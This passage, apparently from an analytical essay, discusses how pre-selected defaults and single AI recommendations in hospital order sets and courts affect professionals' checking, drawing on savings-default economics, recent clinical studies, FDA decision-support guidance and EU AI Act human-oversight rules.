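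Doctors may also check more carefully when a mistake would be dangerous, as the residents with pre-ticked order sets seemed to do. If they left the box ticked for only 5% of the general-ward patients who were likely to bleed, pre-ticking it would lose 100 points instead of 600, and would be better than leaving it empty. So to choose a default, the hospital needs both clinical evidence about the drug and an estimate of how often its doctors miss a wrong entry, which it could get by checking a sample of records.

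### The theory of optimal defaults

Economists have studied a similar choice in retirement saving. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) asked how an employer should enrol new staff in a 401(k), an American workplace savings plan. The employer can enrol them unless they opt out, leave them out unless they sign up, or require them to choose.

Carroll and colleagues found that requiring employees to choose whether to enrol in a savings plan raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points compared with an opt-in system. Three months after joining the company, employees who had to choose had a pattern of saving that would have taken 30 months to emerge under the opt-in system. Many employees in the opt-in system had apparently wanted to save but kept putting it off.

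In the model by Carroll and colleagues, requiring employees to choose a savings rate is best when they strongly tend to procrastinate and want very different rates. If employees all want to save about 6% of their pay, the employer can make 6% the default and few will need to change it. If some want 2% and others 15%, any default is wrong for many of them, and those who procrastinate may stay on it for years. A poor default does less damage if people change it promptly, so there is less reason to force a choice. Carroll and colleagues add that financial illiteracy favours automatic enrolment over a required choice, presumably because people who know little about saving may choose badly.

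Part of this carries over to hospitals. The hip patients are like employees who all want the same savings rate, and patients on the general ward are like a workforce with varied needs. But an employee who stays on a poor savings rate loses their own money, whereas a professional makes the effort to override a default and someone else gets most of the benefit. If a doctor leaves the wrong drug ticked, the patient may bleed, and if a judge accepts a mistaken recommendation to detain, the defendant stays in jail.

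Suppose that removing a pre-selected drug would spare a patient 5 points of harm and take the doctor 2 points of effort. The change is worth making. But if the doctor feels only a fifth of the patient's loss, they count the gain as 1 point, which is less than the effort, and leave the drug in place. A default that busy professionals rarely override may therefore be much worse for patients than we would infer from the same override rate if the professionals were choosing for themselves.

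An employee also chooses a savings rate only once, whereas a doctor may answer the same question for 20 patients in a day. The answer can then become a formality, as it seems to have done in the earlier UCSF trial. Requiring an answer stops employees from putting off the decision, but procrastination matters less in a hospital, and the requirement does not make a hurried doctor think. Doctors also have less time to fix a bad choice, because nurses may give a drug within hours of the order, while an employee can change a savings rate the next month.

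The point about financial knowledge has no simple equivalent either. Trainee doctors know less than senior ones, so they have more to gain from a good default, but they may also be less likely to change a bad one.

### Blank boxes, first answers and regular reviews

Leaving a box blank avoids steering everyone towards the same wrong answer. The order sets at Agrawal's hospital list commonly used medicines but leave them unticked, so a doctor has to select each one and usually edit the details. In the most recent test, a 2026 Memphis study by Lord and colleagues, the average opioid prescription fell, but surgical residents hardly changed what they prescribed. A blank box may therefore not undo habits that doctors learned from the old default number.

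Filling in one blank box per order, at five seconds each, would take about 140 hours a year for 100,000 orders. Agrawal also warns that when software demands too many clicks, doctors are tempted to accept the remaining defaults, so adding compulsory fields to one part of a form could weaken checking in another. A blank box is a safeguard only if the software leaves it blank until someone fills it in. In the 16 Pennsylvania reports about incomplete entries, the software had inserted a value.

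Asking for a provisional judgement before showing the advice gives professionals a chance to think without it. But it can make them ignore good advice as well as bad. In the 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists who answered first went on to correct a mistake in only 10% of the cases where the AI was right. This design makes more sense when the tool is less accurate than its users. It also takes extra time in every case, even easy ones. However, it gives the hospital a record of what professionals would have done on their own, which helps it tell when they already agreed with the tool and when the tool influenced them.

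A program that estimates how well an option suits each patient could pre-select it only when confidence is high. Suppose it can divide the 1,000 general-ward patients into two equal groups, and the clot drug suits 96% of one group and 24% of the other. The hospital ticks the box only for the first group. With a failure rate of 30% and a cost of 5 points for a wrong order, the total is

(500 × 4% × 30% × 5) + (500 × 24% × 30% × 1) = 66 points,

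compared with 180 for the best design in the table. Even if doctors stopped checking the first group altogether, the total would be only 136.

The gain depends on the program's estimates being right. If the drug really suited only 80% of the first group, ticking the box for them would lose 150 points and leaving it empty would lose 120. Doctors might also read an empty box as advice against the drug. The same risk applies to McLaughlin and Spiess's proposal to withhold uncertain recommendations. In the labelling experiment by Levy and colleagues, flagging lower-confidence labels made no noticeable difference, but this is not a good test of the design because the software still filled in those labels.

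Defaults also go out of date. Nine of the Pennsylvania reports involved defaults that no longer matched clinical practice, and the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority advises hospitals to consider how they handle such changes. If new evidence cut the share of patients who should have the clot drug from 90% to 60%, the harm from leaving the box ticked by default would rise from 150 points to 600.

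A review of a default needs better evidence than a low override rate, since people also keep wrong defaults. The University of Michigan used a sounder method, basing its tonsillectomy default on the number of doses earlier patients had used. The drawback is that collecting such data for every order set takes staff time.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of autonomy for AI in healthcare. Once software can prepare an order that is ready to carry out, they would require a clinician to give explicit, informed approval in each case before the order goes ahead. Signing a whole queue of orders at once would probably not meet that standard unless the clinician had considered each one. The proposal is untested, and Liu and Liu call for independent studies of its feasibility, its burden on staff and its effects on care.

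### FDA guidance on single recommendations

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes decision support software that meets four criteria. Under Criterion 3, the software must support professionals or give them recommendations. Under Criterion 4, professionals must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

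In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the FDA wrote that automation bias may be more likely when software gives one specific answer than when it gives a list, because users are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information. It concluded that software that recommends a specific treatment or gives a patient's risk score for a specific disease fails Criterion 3 and is therefore a device.

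The FDA replaced that guidance in January 2026. Under *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that gives one specific answer still fails Criterion 3, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program can recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes this as allowing single-recommendation software to count as "non-device". That overstates the change, because the FDA has changed what it intends to enforce, not how it interprets the law.

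The exception's scope is unclear. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA does not define how developers should decide when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. A developer might argue that the clot drug is the only appropriate option for most hip patients, but that would not make it appropriate for the 10% who are likely to bleed.

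The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to Criterion 4. It dropped the claim about single answers but kept its warning that the bias increases when people have to act quickly. The exception therefore covers a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but not one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

Cooley criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with only one paper, from 2004. Newer evidence on single recommendations is mixed. In the 2026 sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, doctors did no worse with a single recommendation than with two or three options, which gives little support to the view that a list is safer. But a single recommendation moved doctors towards the AI's plan whether the advice was good or poor, so the FDA's earlier concern had some basis.

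Both versions of the guidance focus more on how many options the software offers than on whether one is already selected. They include order sets "for an HCP to choose from" (HCP means health care professional) among the software that meets Criterion 3, and that description does not distinguish ticked boxes from empty ones. An order set with five drugs, one of them ticked, offers a list of options, but it works like a single answer for a doctor who signs without reading it.

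The FDA is also considering rules for medical devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes an FDA discussion paper that proposes assessing these devices by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of an error would be. The Chamber, a business group, supports this general approach and notes that some of these devices can initiate clinical orders. A device whose orders go ahead unless a doctor cancels them should score higher for independence than one that displays the same orders as suggestions.

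### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the systems give information or recommendations for human decisions. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output.

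Allowing overrides adds little protection, because doctors and judges could already override almost all the defaults and recommendations in the studies of hospitals and courts, and many still kept them. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either. A surgeon who knows about it may still leave the default at 30 tablets because changing the number is tedious. Several of the Michigan surgeons who prescribed the default quantity wrongly believed that it had not influenced them.

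*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a hospital's staffing affects how long doctors have to check an answer, but the company that built the software does not control staffing. Article 14 does contain a broader duty to design high-risk systems and their interfaces so that people can oversee them effectively. A regulator could use this duty to challenge a pre-selected answer that users rarely check, but the article does not mention pre-selection.

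None of these duties applies yet. The EU had planned to apply the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but that summer it postponed them to 2 December 2027 (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

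The deadline for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws is 2 August 2028. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* lists medical devices in this group and migration and border control tools in the group with the 2027 deadline. An ordinary order set that enters the same number for every patient contains no AI, so Article 14 will not cover it on either date.
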